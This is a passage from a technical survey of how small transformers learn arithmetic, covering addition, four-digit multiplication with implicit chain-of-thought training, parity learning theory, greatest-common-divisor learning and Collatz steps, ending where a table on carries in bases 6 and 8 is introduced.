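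A fairer comparison would keep the design the same and change only whether the weights are set by hand or learned. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (Liu, 2026) comes close to this. Liu replaced attention with short convolutions, which combine each token with its neighbours in a fixed window, and treated digits as numbers instead of arbitrary labels. By Liu's estimate, about 10 parameters should be enough in principle, but the network that learned the task had 181. Liu says the extra capacity is needed because weights in the ratio 1:10:100 are hard to learn and some hidden units can stop responding during training. However, the lower figure is an estimate for a network with hand-set weights, and no one has shown that 181 is the fewest parameters that training needs.

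Training may be unable to find some hand-built solutions. The 36-parameter adder's creator doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn it, because its very large scores would make training unstable and hardly anyone trains in double precision. A transformer can represent many procedures for addition, but gradient descent can reach only some of them from a random start. This seems a more useful way to think about the gap between hand-built and trained models than the ratio of their sizes.

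A network can reach the 99% pass mark without a complete carry rule. One that fails whenever a carry has to cross three or more columns would still pass, as would one using a similar shortcut, for which Liu gives an accuracy of 99.5%. One trained entry on the board has 95 parameters and scored 99.03%, so a small parameter count doesn't guarantee a complete rule.

### Other lengths

Zarechnev and Ganesan report tests only on the ten-digit task. Shorter numbers fit the same format when padded with zeros, but the random test contains few of them. Nine in ten of its operands have ten digits, and about one in 100,000 has five or fewer.

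Little evidence exists for numbers longer than ten digits, and none of these projects has published a systematic test of them. *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder* (Arch222) reports a perfect score on 100,000 ten-digit sums for a network with hand-set weights, and states that it deliberately doesn't support more than ten digits. In an online discussion, *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers* (ks2048, 2026), a commenter reported a single example in which a trained network with 311 parameters answered 12345678900+1 with 96913456789.

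The position codes are a reason to expect failure on longer numbers. MicroAdder's code has ten places around a ring, so an eleventh column would land on the same place as the units, and only a small term that grows along the number would separate them. The carry rule in Ganesan's design works for any length, but the position code has to make one turn every n+1 tokens for n-digit numbers. For 20 digits, neighbouring columns would be 17° apart instead of 33°. If attention scores are 60 times the cosine of the angle between positions, a token in a neighbouring column would then get about 7% of the weight of a matching one, up from less than 0.01%. The design would probably need sharper attention as well as a new period to add 20-digit numbers reliably.

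## Four-digit multiplication: where answers alone are not enough

A transformer with 57 trained parameters can add two ten-digit numbers, but much larger ones have failed to learn to multiply two four-digit numbers from answers alone. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares a small network that failed with networks of the same design that succeeded. The successful networks had help with intermediate results during training, but wrote no steps when tested.

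### One design, trained in three ways

The networks have two layers with four attention heads and start from random weights. They read and write numbers with the lowest digit first, so 8331×5015=41779965 becomes 1338×5105=56997714. The training set has 80,800 products, about one in a thousand of the 81 million possible questions. The results were:

| Training | Network | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
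| Answers alone | 2 layers, 4 heads | About 1% |
| Answers alone | 12 layers, 8 heads | About 1% |
| Implicit chain of thought | 2 layers, 4 heads | 100% |
| Answers plus an added loss on a running sum | 2 layers, 4 heads | 99% |

The small network trained on answers alone also got only about 1% of its training problems right, so it had not memorised them, though it got about 81% of individual digits right. These scores did not improve between 13 and 60 passes through the data. The 12-layer network got 80% of digits right.

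Bai and colleagues trained their implicit chain-of-thought model using a recipe from Deng, Choi and Shieber's *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). For example, 12×34=408 is written with its digits reversed, as 21×43=804. Long multiplication gives 12×4=48 and 12×30=360, so the written steps are 84+063. The network first learns to write these steps and then the answer. Training then removes the steps one token at a time from the left, leaving 4+063, then +063, and so on until only the answer remains. At each stage, the network has to compute internally something it used to write down.

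Each removal changes the loss abruptly, which can upset training. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimiser's stored statistics each time, and occasionally removed a few more tokens than the schedule required, so that the next stage was not entirely new to the model. In seven-digit multiplication, accuracy fell when they left out either measure, removed tokens from the right-hand end, or removed 16 tokens per pass instead of eight. With the full method, GPT-2 Small (a pretrained language model with 117 million weights) multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and no written steps. It still needed some written steps for 11-digit numbers, but got over 70% right without writing all of them.

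Bai and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass, and their network reached 100% after 13 passes. By then it was doing the same task as the network that failed, with the same number of weights. A two-layer transformer can therefore represent a working procedure for four-digit multiplication, and the other network failed because its training didn't lead to one.

### The running sum

Number the digits from the right, so that a(0) and b(0) are the units digits. Column k of the product collects every digit product a(i)·b(j) for which i+j=k. The running sum of a column is the total of its digit products plus the carry that comes in:

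running sum(k) = Σ a(i)·b(j) + carry(k−1), over all i+j=k

The answer digit is the running sum mod 10, and the carry out is the running sum divided by 10 and rounded down. For 12×34:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2×4 = 8 | None | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1×3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

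Two four-digit numbers have 16 digit products, and most of them fall in the middle columns. The table below gives the number in each column, the largest possible running sum (which occurs in 9999×9999), and what happened to that digit when Bai and colleagues trained on answers alone:

| Answer digit | Digit products in its column | Largest running sum | Training on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
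| Units | 1 | 81 | Learned early |
| Tens | 2 | 170 | Learned early |
| Hundreds | 3 | 260 | Learned later |
| Thousands | 4 | 350 | Never learned |
| Ten-thousands | 3 | 278 | Never learned |
| Hundred-thousands | 2 | 189 | Never learned |
| Millions | 1 | 99 | Never learned |
| Ten-millions | 0 | 9 | Learned early |

The highest digit depends on the rough size of the product, which the leading digits of the two numbers nearly determine. The units digit depends only on the product of the two numbers' units digits. Middle digits are harder because they depend on many digit products. The ten-thousands digit, for example, depends on the three products in its own column and, through the carry, on the ten products in the columns to its right. A rough estimate of the answer doesn't help much, because a small error in the estimate can change the digit completely.

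When adding, a network that writes the lowest digit first can recover each carry from the digit it has just written. This works less well in multiplication, where a carry can be as large as 35, because the digit just written gives only the last digit of the carry into its column. The network could work out the rest from the digit products one column further back. But to write the ten-thousands digit this way, it would still have to combine ten digit products from three columns, which together involve all eight digits of the question.

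A year earlier, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, had shown the effect of overlapping products more directly. (This was before their study of addition.) They multiplied five-digit numbers with a one-layer network that writes the lowest digit first, and varied which digits of the second number could differ from zero. The table gives the accuracy for each answer digit in per cent, starting with the units:

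| Digits that vary | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Units and ten-thousands | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 34 | 43 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All five | 100 | 36 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 | 100 |

In the second row, long multiplication has two lines to add, one for each varying digit. They overlap only in the fifth and sixth columns, and those are the digits the network gets wrong. When all five digits vary, accuracy on the middle digits of the answer falls to about 10%, which is chance.

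### Where training on answers stalls

Bai and colleagues recorded the loss and gradient size for each answer digit during training. The loss for the units, tens and highest digits fell to near zero almost at once, and the loss for the hundreds digit did so later. From then on, only the four remaining digits produced any gradient, yet their losses levelled off. The 12-layer network followed the same pattern.

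The four stalled digits cannot all have been at chance, because the network would then have got only about 55% of digits right instead of 81%. A network that was at chance on two digits and always got the other six right would get 78% of digits and 1% of whole answers right, which is close to the reported figures. So the network probably predicted some of the middle digits better than chance but not reliably, and the others barely better than chance.

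Bai and colleagues also changed one digit of a question at a time and measured how much the scores for each answer digit moved, using 1,000 problems for each combination. In the successful network, which was trained with implicit chain of thought, the answer digits responded to the question digits they depend on. In the network trained on answers alone, some of these links were missing for the middle answer digits. Linear probes on the second layer also recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful network.

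The researchers conclude that a network trained on answers alone lacks these long-range links and so gets stuck in a local optimum, a state that small changes to the weights can't improve. The flat loss curves fit this explanation, but they would also fit a very long plateau that the network would eventually leave. Training covered 80,800 problems 60 times, or fewer than five million examples, which may be too few to tell the two apart.

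### How the successful network multiplies

The network trained with implicit chain of thought uses its first layer to collect pairs of digits and its second layer to retrieve them. In 8331×5015, the hundreds digit of the answer needs 3×5, 3×1 and 1×0 from its own column, plus a carry that depends on 3×5 and 1×1 in the tens column and 1×5 in the units column. Bai and colleagues traced where the network gets these products:

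| Position in the sequence | Pairs that first-layer heads attend to there | Pairs in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Units digit of the second number | a(2) and b(0) | 3 and 5 |
| Hundreds digit of the second number | a(1) and b(1); a(0) and b(2) | 3 and 1; 1 and 0 |
| Units digit of the answer | a(1) and b(0); a(0) and b(1) | 3 and 5; 1 and 1 |

Just before the network writes the hundreds digit, two heads in the second layer attend to these positions, among others, and so receive all five pairs. The researchers are less sure how the network gets the sixth pair, a(0) and b(0), which has little effect on the hundreds digit. They found similar patterns for the other answer digits and describe them as trees, with pairs of digits as the leaves.

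The network does much of this work while it is still processing the second number. The work also requires two layers, like the carry circuit in the accurate adders, but each column here involves up to four pairs of digits instead of one.

What the first layer stores is not obviously a product. If a head gives a share α of its attention to one digit and the rest to the other, its output is approximately

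α·A + (1−α)·B

where A and B are vectors for the two digits. The set of all such outputs is a Minkowski sum, which means that it contains every point of one set added to every point of another. When Bai and colleagues plotted the outputs, they saw a cluster for each value of one digit, and within each cluster a smaller copy of the same shape for the values of the other. Such a vector identifies the pair. Converting it into a product takes a non-linear step, which the attention patterns do not show. Bai and colleagues call their analysis partial, and the tree itself rests on where the heads attend and not on ablations of those heads.

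The network represents single digits with waves, like the networks for modular addition. In a three-dimensional plot of its last hidden state, the digits 0 to 9 form the corners of a pentagonal prism. Apart from scaling, the digit n is at

(cos 72°n, sin 72°n, (−1)ⁿ)

The last coordinate places even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. The first two coordinates depend only on the digit's remainder when divided by 5, so 3 and 8 are directly opposite each other on the two pentagons. Each digit has a different combination of parity and remainder, so these coordinates identify it.

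A constant and five wave terms explain a median of 99% of the variance in the last hidden state, 95% in the output weights of the last feed-forward layer and 84% in the embedding. The same terms would explain about 56% of the variance in ten random numbers, so the first two figures are much stronger evidence than the third. The last hidden state of the network trained on answers alone showed no obvious pattern.

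### Training on the running sum

If the failing network lacks the running sum, training it to compute one should help. Bai and colleagues attached a small linear predictor to two attention heads in the second layer. At each answer digit, the predictor had to output that column's running sum, and they added its squared error to the loss.

With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. It learned the digits at both ends first and worked inwards, finishing with the hundred-thousands digit. Its first layer pairs up digits in a similar way. One head in the second layer also attends simultaneously to all the digits that the current answer digit depends on, a pattern the researchers hadn't seen in the other network.

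This network never trained on written steps, but its loss included a target for its hidden states, so it still had step supervision. The experiment strongly supports the diagnosis because the only change was the training target for two heads. It doesn't show that the running sum is the only target that would work. The fix is also specific to multiplication, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, and supplying the target requires already knowing the procedure.

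### Parity, the simple case

Researchers had studied this kind of failure in a simpler task called parity, in which a network reads a string of bits and has to decide whether the number of 1s at certain positions is odd or even. The training data doesn't say which positions matter.

Suppose the answer depends on the bits in four positions. If you know three of those bits, you still have only a 50% chance of guessing the answer, the same as if you knew none. Gradient descent makes small changes that slightly improve the predictions, but finding three of the four positions doesn't improve them, so training does not reinforce that partial progress.

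Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, build on an earlier theorem that measures how little information the gradient contains. Let N be the number of possible sets of positions, and let F be a bound on the size of the network's gradients. The gradient of the loss for a particular set then typically differs from the average over all sets by no more than

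F / √N

The network can learn which positions count only from this difference. When 32 of the 64 positions count, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so the difference is less than a billionth of F. Rounding errors or random variation in a finite training set can hide a signal that small.

Intermediate targets make the signal much larger. Suppose the model is also trained to predict the parity of pairs of bits, then of pairs of those results, and so on up to the final answer. If each bit is represented as +1 or −1, the parity of two bits is their product. When t is an intermediate target and u and v are the two bits that determine it, t·u·v is 1 in every example, so the sum over 100,000 examples is 100,000. For a wrong pair, the product is +1 or −1 at random, and the sum is typically a few hundred. The gradient contains sums of this kind, so it clearly favours the right pair.

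Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can then learn any such parity in a single update, provided that training supplies the correct earlier results at each step. They also ran experiments with more ordinary settings, on 64-bit strings with 32 positions that count. A network that could generate all the intermediate results, but had a loss only on the final one, made no progress in 350 passes. Its outputs stayed near zero, halfway between the two answers. The network solved the task when it had a loss on every step and received the correct earlier results as input. When it had to use its own earlier results instead, still with a loss on every step, it improved on the steps for a while and then became unstable, because early mistakes spoiled all the later results.

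Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, had already proved a gap of this kind for recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one token at a time. The number of updates needed grows polynomially with the length of the string with intermediate targets, and exponentially without them. They extend the polynomial bound to any function computable in polynomial time, as long as each intermediate result depends on only a few earlier ones. In their experiments, a much larger transformer, the size of BERT-base, easily learned 32-bit parity with intermediate targets, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps.

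The impossibility results apply only to gradient descent that uses an averaged, slightly inaccurate gradient. Wies and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent can learn parity from a specially constructed starting point. The data also contains enough information to find the right positions, since Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can do so from about as many examples as there are bits.

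Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure called the globality degree, which applies to other tasks too. It is the smallest number of input tokens that tell you something useful about the answer, if you also know how often each token occurs in the input. The parity of k bits out of n has degree k when k is at most n/2. If the network writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new result depends only on the previous result and one more bit, so the degree falls to 2.

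Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance on a task only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They call this limit the globality barrier. They have proved it only for the task of telling whether three points on a graph lie on the same loop, and under technical assumptions. In that proof, a scratchpad doesn't remove the barrier if the loss ignores what the network writes there. This matches Kim and Suzuki's experiment, in which room for intermediate results didn't help without targets for them.

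### How closely multiplication resembles parity

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that in binary multiplication, each bit of the product is the parity of the bit products in its column and the carries from lower columns. The middle column has the most bit products, so its parity involves the most terms. The paper proves that a transformer whose heads each attend to a single position needs a scratchpad at least proportional to the length of the numbers to compute the middle bit. The middle digits were also the hardest in its experiments.

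Four-digit decimal multiplication is a milder case. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't rule out learning a task with only eight input digits. Partial knowledge also helps a little, whereas it doesn't help at all with parity. The product of two random digits is even 75% of the time, so if you know that one of the four products in the thousands column is odd, their total is odd 56% of the time, though the incoming carry weakens this effect. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect slow progress on the middle digits, but it leaves open whether enough data or a better choice of problems could make up for the weak signal.

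### Easier problems in place of steps

Qiu and colleagues show that the choice of problems can make up for training on answers alone. They started with a one-layer network that writes the highest digit first and gets no five-digit products right. They then reversed the answers, added layers, and included a larger share of easy problems, in which the second number has at most one nonzero digit. They still computed the loss only on the answers.

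| Changes to the baseline | Exact match on five-digit products |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Reversed answers only | 0.0% |
| Easy problems only | 0.0% |
| More layers only | 1.6% |
| More layers and reversed answers | 8.7% |
| More layers and easy problems | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

Bai and colleagues trained their 12-layer network on reversed answers but without extra easy problems, so its failure is consistent with the 8.7% here. Accuracy also depends on depth. With reversed answers, Qiu and colleagues got 33.6% with two layers, 97.4% with four and 99.9% with twelve.

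The easy problems probably work because their final answers provide some of the intermediate results of harder problems. In the long multiplication of 57257×51422, one of the lines to add is 57257×2=114514. If 57257×00002 is also a training problem, the network is trained on that line as a final answer. This is still final-answer supervision, since no problem comes with its steps, but whoever chose the mix of problems knew how the task breaks down. Plain sums helped Exoo and colleagues' network with variables in much the same way. The share of easy problems has to be moderate, because with too many of them the network doesn't learn the hard ones.

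Other results suggest that transformers can learn four-digit multiplication without this help. Satariyan and colleagues trained six-layer networks from scratch without written steps, using separators between the digits and training data balanced by carries. Three runs reached 78%, 80% and 89%. Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on answers alone with 808,000 problems, ten times as many as Bai and colleagues used, and it reached 29%. They also list scores for MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic. Without written steps, these scores rise from 80% with 100 million weights to 95% with two billion.

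The word "can't" in Bai and colleagues' title is therefore too strong. Their networks failed when trained on 80,800 random products, and adding layers didn't help. In other studies, more data, different formatting or a better mix of problems has led to partial or nearly complete success. Bai and colleagues' account of what the failing network lacks can still be right, since all of these changes could make the missing links easier to learn.

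### Is the layout to blame?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, rejects the diagnosis and argues that the long-range links are a "mirage". They appear, in Wei's view, because researchers write the problem as a single line of tokens and ask for the answer in a fixed number of layers. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring digits.

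Wei's alternative arranges two binary numbers as a grid, in which the cell in row i and column j contains a(i)·b(j). At every step, values outside the first column move diagonally, one row down and one column to the left. In the first column, each cell keeps its remainder on division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. For 3×3, or 11×11 in binary, the first column changes as follows, with the lowest bit first:

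1, 1, 0, 0 → 1, 2, 1, 0 → 1, 0, 2, 0 → 1, 0, 0, 1

The last state is 9. No cell ever needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours.

A neural cellular automaton, which is a small network that applies the same rule to every cell repeatedly, learned this process with 321 parameters. Wei trained it on numbers of two to six bits. It then got every tested product right at lengths of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length, although each of the longer lengths was tested on only 50 products. Training succeeded from all ten random starting points.

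This shows that multiplication has a simple local procedure that a network can learn and apply to very long numbers. It is much weaker evidence about learning from answers alone, because the grid already contains every digit product in a useful place and the network only has to add them up. Wei also used a very complete form of step supervision, training the network on random intermediate states of the grid with the correct next state as the target.

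The layout alone isn't enough either. Wei gave the same grid and training to five other designs, including three transformers with 6,625 parameters. All of them learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed when applying the rule repeatedly to larger grids. Wei takes this as evidence that the layout and the type of network have to suit each other. A two-layer transformer that reads digits in a line still has to handle the long-range links, whatever their cause, and Bai and colleagues' successful network had to learn them. Wei's experiments also cover only binary numbers, whose carry rules are simpler than those for decimals.

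### Written steps that are too large

Step supervision can also fail if one step is too hard. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained six-layer networks with about 10.6 million non-embedding weights to write out their working for all four operations. For multiplication, the scratchpad splits both numbers by place value, lists all the partial products and then adds them in a single step.

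The best network got only 11.2% of 1,000 multiplication problems right, although the largest were three digits by two. For 983×43, it correctly wrote the partial products 36000, 2700, 3200, 240, 120 and 9, but gave their sum as 43992 instead of 42269. The same network got 93% of ordinary addition problems right, with numbers of up to three digits. Kasliwal concludes that it can multiply digits and place the zeros, but can't add as many as nine numbers in a single step. One would expect the same from Wies and colleagues' theorem, which requires each intermediate result to depend on only a few earlier ones.

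But the long sum can't be the only problem. A quarter of the test problems were a one-digit number times a two-digit one, which leaves only two partial products to add. If the network had solved even half of these, its total accuracy would have been at least 12.5%. The study used one random seed and a tokenizer that groups digits irregularly. Tokens were also sampled according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one, so a long scratchpad had many chances to go wrong.

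Kasliwal suggests adding the partial products two at a time but has not tested this. The written steps that Bai and colleagues gradually removed already added only two numbers at a time. For 8331×5015, they show 41655 and 83310, then the running total, 124965, before the next partial product is added.

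## Greatest common divisors and Collatz steps: rules learned for classes of inputs

The networks that failed at four-digit multiplication got middle digits wrong in nearly every answer. By contrast, networks trained on greatest common divisors or the Collatz sequence get almost every input of some kinds right and almost every input of other kinds wrong. Their wrong answers are regular enough that researchers can infer much of the procedure the networks use.

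### A list of divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. The standard method, Euclid's algorithm, repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder from dividing it by the smaller. Starting from 84 and 60, it gives 60 and 24, then 24 and 12. Since 12 divides 24, the GCD is 12. The method works for every pair of numbers, in any base.

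Charton (2024), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to compute greatest common divisors from answers alone. An encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, processes the input, and a decoder outputs the answer one digit at a time. Training used pairs of random numbers up to a million, with new pairs generated throughout.

Two random numbers have GCD k with probability 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for a GCD of 1 and less than 0.1% for a GCD of 30. A network that always answers 1 therefore gets most random pairs right. For this reason, Charton added a second score, the number of GCDs from 1 to 100 that the network gets right, with about 1,000 test pairs for each GCD.

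In base 10, the network got 84.7% of random pairs right but only 13 of the 100 GCDs. Nearly all pairs with the same GCD produced the same answer, right or wrong, and that answer depended on the base:

| True GCD | Answer in base 2 | Base 10 | Base 30 | Base 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| 24 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 1 |
| 30 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31 |
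| 64 | 64 | 16 | 8 | 1 |

One rule explains all of these answers. During training the network builds up a list of integers, and it answers with the largest one that divides both inputs. In base 10 the list contains 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each of these multiplied by 5 or 25. For the inputs 30 and 60, the common divisors on the list are 1, 2, 5 and 10, so the network answers 10 instead of 30.

The list depends on the base because a number's last digits show whether it is divisible by factors of the base. In base 10, the last digit identifies multiples of 5, and the last two identify multiples of 4 and 25, but the last digits give no information about divisibility by 3. In base 2, the network only has to count the zeros at the end of each number and take the smaller count. Because 31 is prime, the last digits in base 31 identify only multiples of 31. Larger networks didn't help, and accuracy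 in base 31 stayed at about 61% as the network grew from roughly 300,000 weights to 714 million.

The procedure has no connection with Euclid's algorithm, and it ends in a guess. The last digits of 30 and 60 show that both are multiples of 10, but the GCD could still be 10, 30, 70 or 90. A GCD of 10 is nine times as common as one of 30, so 10 is the best guess. Such a network should be right whenever the GCD has no prime factors outside the base. The share of random pairs for which this is true is

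(6/π²) · Π p²/(p² − 1)

where the product runs over the primes p that divide the base. This gives 84.4% for base 10, 71.2% for base 15 and 95.0% for base 30, and the networks scored 84.7%, 71.7% and 94.7%. (Charton's own formula combines the primes differently and gives 80.3% for base 15, which is too high.) The base-30 network got only 27 of the 100 GCDs right despite its score of nearly 95%.

### How the training data changes the list

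In large bases, the list of divisors can grow to include small primes that don't divide the base. A network using base 1000 got 13 GCDs right after 84 epochs, each of 300,000 new examples, and the loss then stayed flat for about 100 epochs. Between epochs 188 and 193, accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. By epoch 220, the network had combined 3 with its other divisors and got 22 GCDs right. Charton compares this to a sieve, because each new prime splits every existing class of inputs into multiples and non-multiples of that prime. The sudden jump resembles grokking, but it didn't follow overfitting, because the network never saw examples repeated often enough to memorise them.

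The choice of training examples made a large difference. When Charton drew the inputs uniformly, 90% of them were above 100,000. Log-uniform sampling instead gives one-digit numbers as large a share as six-digit ones, so the network sees many easy problems. Charton also tried making large GCDs more common, by sampling GCD k with probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The table shows how many GCDs up to 100 the networks got right:

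| Training data | Base 10 | Best result in any base |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform inputs | 13 | 38 (base 420) |
| Log-uniform inputs | 48 | 73 (base 2401) |
| Log-uniform inputs and GCDs | 65 | 91 (base 1000 and several others) |

The networks that got 91 greatest common divisors right followed the same rule with a longer list of divisors, and they missed only the nine primes from 59 to 97.

This account fails when every GCD from 1 to 100 is equally common in the training data. In base 10, the network still sorted its inputs into the same classes, but its prediction for a class changed from one epoch to the next, because predicting the smallest GCD in the class no longer gave a lower loss than predicting any other. For pairs with GCDs of 1, 3, 7, 9 and so on, which it can't distinguish, it predicted 1 at epoch 266, 73 at epoch 268, 7 at epoch 269 and 13 at epoch 270. Accuracy on random pairs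 fell from 81% to 6% in a single epoch because the network stopped predicting 1 for this class.

In base 1000, the network's answers eventually became even less regular, with up to 18 different answers for one class. But it kept learning and got 95 of the 100 GCDs right, more than any network that followed the simple rule. It was least accurate on the smallest GCDs, getting 43% of pairs right when the GCD was 1.

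Changing how often each GCD occurs did not affect how the base-10 network classified its inputs, but it did change the answer for each class. The same change would have no effect on Euclid's algorithm. The network had therefore learned a real but partial algorithm: it tested for some divisors, then gave the most common answer among the remaining possibilities.

### When a class gives only a hint

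In other tasks, sorting inputs into classes gives only a statistical hint about the answer. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, trained small transformers on the Möbius function, which is 0 if a square greater than 1 divides the input n. Otherwise n is "squarefree", and the function is 1 or −1 depending on whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors. According to the summary in *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026), the networks had some success using a number's remainders on division by primes to predict whether it was squarefree, but they struggled to predict the Möbius function itself better than by guessing.

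A network can have some success at the first task with very little arithmetic. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, compared with 41% of even ones, so a network that answers "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right 70% of the time. This shortcut uses a correlation instead of checking for square factors. There is no such correlation for the sign. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* proves that, for several types of learning method, predicting the sign from a number's digits even slightly better than chance takes a number of examples that grows faster than any polynomial. The difficulty resembles that of learning parity, where partial knowledge doesn't improve the prediction.

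### Long Collatz steps

A Collatz sequence starts from any positive integer. If the current number n is even, the next is n/2, and if n is odd, the next is (3n+1)/2. Lothar Collatz conjectured in 1937 that every such sequence eventually reaches 1.

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers to jump several places ahead in this sequence. Their "long step" starts from an odd number, applies (3n+1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. From 7, the sequence goes 7, 11, 17, 26, 13, so the long step takes 7 to 13. If the first loop runs k times and the second k′ times, the result is

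κ(n) = ((3/2)ᵏ · (n+1) − 1) / 2^k′

For n=7, k is 3 and k′ is 1, which gives (27 − 1)/2 = 13. The arithmetic is simple once k and k′ are known, but both depend on n.

The Collatz experiments used 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, trained on about 300 million odd numbers up to a trillion. The loss covered only the digits of κ(n), the result of the long Collatz step. The first 50 million odd numbers have 23.5 million different results, so a network can't succeed by giving the most common answer for each class of inputs, as it can with GCDs.

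The best networks, in bases 16, 24 and 32, got 99.7% of held-out numbers right. All the even bases scored above 80%. Most odd bases scored between 55% and 72%, but base 11 reached 37% and base 3 reached 25%. Accuracy rose in sudden jumps and levelled off at the same few values in different bases.

Each jump came from a new class of inputs with the same remainder on division by a power of 2, or equivalently the same last binary digits. Accuracy on a class was either over 95% or under 1%. The first classes were:

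| Accuracy after learning | New loop lengths (k, k′) | Binary endings | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | (1, 1) | 001 | 9 → 14 → 7 |
| 37.5% | (2, 1) | 1011 | 11 → 17 → 26 → 13 |
| 56% | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 1101 and 00111 | 13 → 20 → 10 → 5; 7 → 11 → 17 → 26 → 13 |
| 72% | (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 00101, 10011 and 101111 | 5 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1; 19 → 29 → 44 → 22 → 11 |

These classes are exactly the inputs with particular loop lengths. The loop length k is the number of 1s at the end of n in binary, so 7, which is 111 in binary, has k=3. Charton and Narayanan prove that the last k+k′+1 binary digits of n determine both k and k′. For any given pair of loop lengths, 1/2^(k+k′) of odd numbers have that pair, which explains the accuracy levels. The networks learned the common, short loops first.

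The base determines how easily a network can find those binary digits. In base 32, each digit contains exactly five of them. In an odd base, even telling whether a number is odd requires all its digits. Yet networks trained in odd bases learned the same classes in the same order. The networks for bases 15 and 17 each scored about 81%, and they were both right or both wrong on 98% of the 100,000 test numbers.

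### The right arithmetic with the wrong loop lengths

The wrong answers show what a network does with a class it hasn't learned. In odd bases, about 70% of errors were exactly the correct answer multiplied by a power of 2, as if the network had stopped halving too soon. When k was 1, the base-27 network could handle up to three halvings, and for inputs that needed more, it gave the result after three. On that pattern, its answer for 21 should be 4, which is 32 halved three times, but the correct answer is 1, which takes two more halvings.

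Exact answers and these power-of-two errors made up 93% of the base-27 network's output. Most of its other errors came from inputs where k was larger than any value it had learned. The network usually treated these inputs as if k were the largest value it had learned and k′ were 1. Networks in even bases made similar mistakes, but their answers were wrong by a factor slightly off from an exact power of 2, because they had learned that every answer is odd.

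Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks learned the arithmetic and that the hard part was working out how long each loop should run. The outputs strongly support this, but they don't show that anything like a loop exists inside the network. For fixed k and k′, the formula simplifies to

κ(n) = (3ᵏ · (n+1) − 2ᵏ) / 2^(k+k′)

which is a straight-line function of n. A network could store the two coefficients for each pair of loop lengths and choose between them, without repeating any operation. Charton and Narayanan treated the networks as black boxes and did not examine their weights, so their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities.

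Either way, the procedure is incomplete. The base-32 network failed on every number whose binary form ends in more than nine 1s. Only about one odd number in 500 has such an ending, so these failures barely affect the score on a random test, as with failures on the longest carry chains in addition. Still, 93% of the network's wrong answers were within 1% of the correct value.

Several further experiments tested how the networks find the loop lengths:

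- **Predicting only k and k′.** This removes the arithmetic, but it made the task harder in most bases. Networks in odd bases never got beyond 25%, because they always answered k=1 and k′=1. In base 30, accuracy was 56%, compared with about 90% for the full long step.
- **Converting between bases.** Networks trained to rewrite numbers in another base succeeded only in easy cases, such as base 4 to base 2. The odd-base networks are therefore unlikely to convert their input to binary first, and how they find its binary ending remains unknown.
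- **Making long loops more common.** When Charton and Narayanan sampled k from 1 to 16 with equal probability, networks in odd bases scored close to zero. Base 24 rose to 100%, but several other even bases got worse.

In the multiplication experiments, the network that learned with the help of a target for an intermediate result was also trained on the answer, so its success need not conflict with the first result here. Charton and Narayanan suggest that a model trained to predict only k and k′ gets stuck on the constant answer, because that answer gets at least one of the two numbers right 75% of the time and small improvements hardly lower the loss. No constant answer works as well for the digits of κ(n).

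### One Collatz step, digit by digit

Long steps are hard partly because the model has to find the loop lengths. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) avoids this by training networks on a single Collatz step, which is n/2 for even numbers and 3n+1 for odd ones. The remaining difficulty is mainly in the carries, which behave very differently from one base to another.

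To calculate 3n+1 in base b, start from the right. Each digit d and incoming carry c produce an outgoing carry of

⌊(3d + c) / b⌋

The carry is always 0, 1 or 2, and the "+1" acts as a carry of 1 into the units. Gomezjurado Gonzalez's carry measure concerns how far the current digit alone determines the carry that leaves its position. The table shows this for bases 6 and 8:

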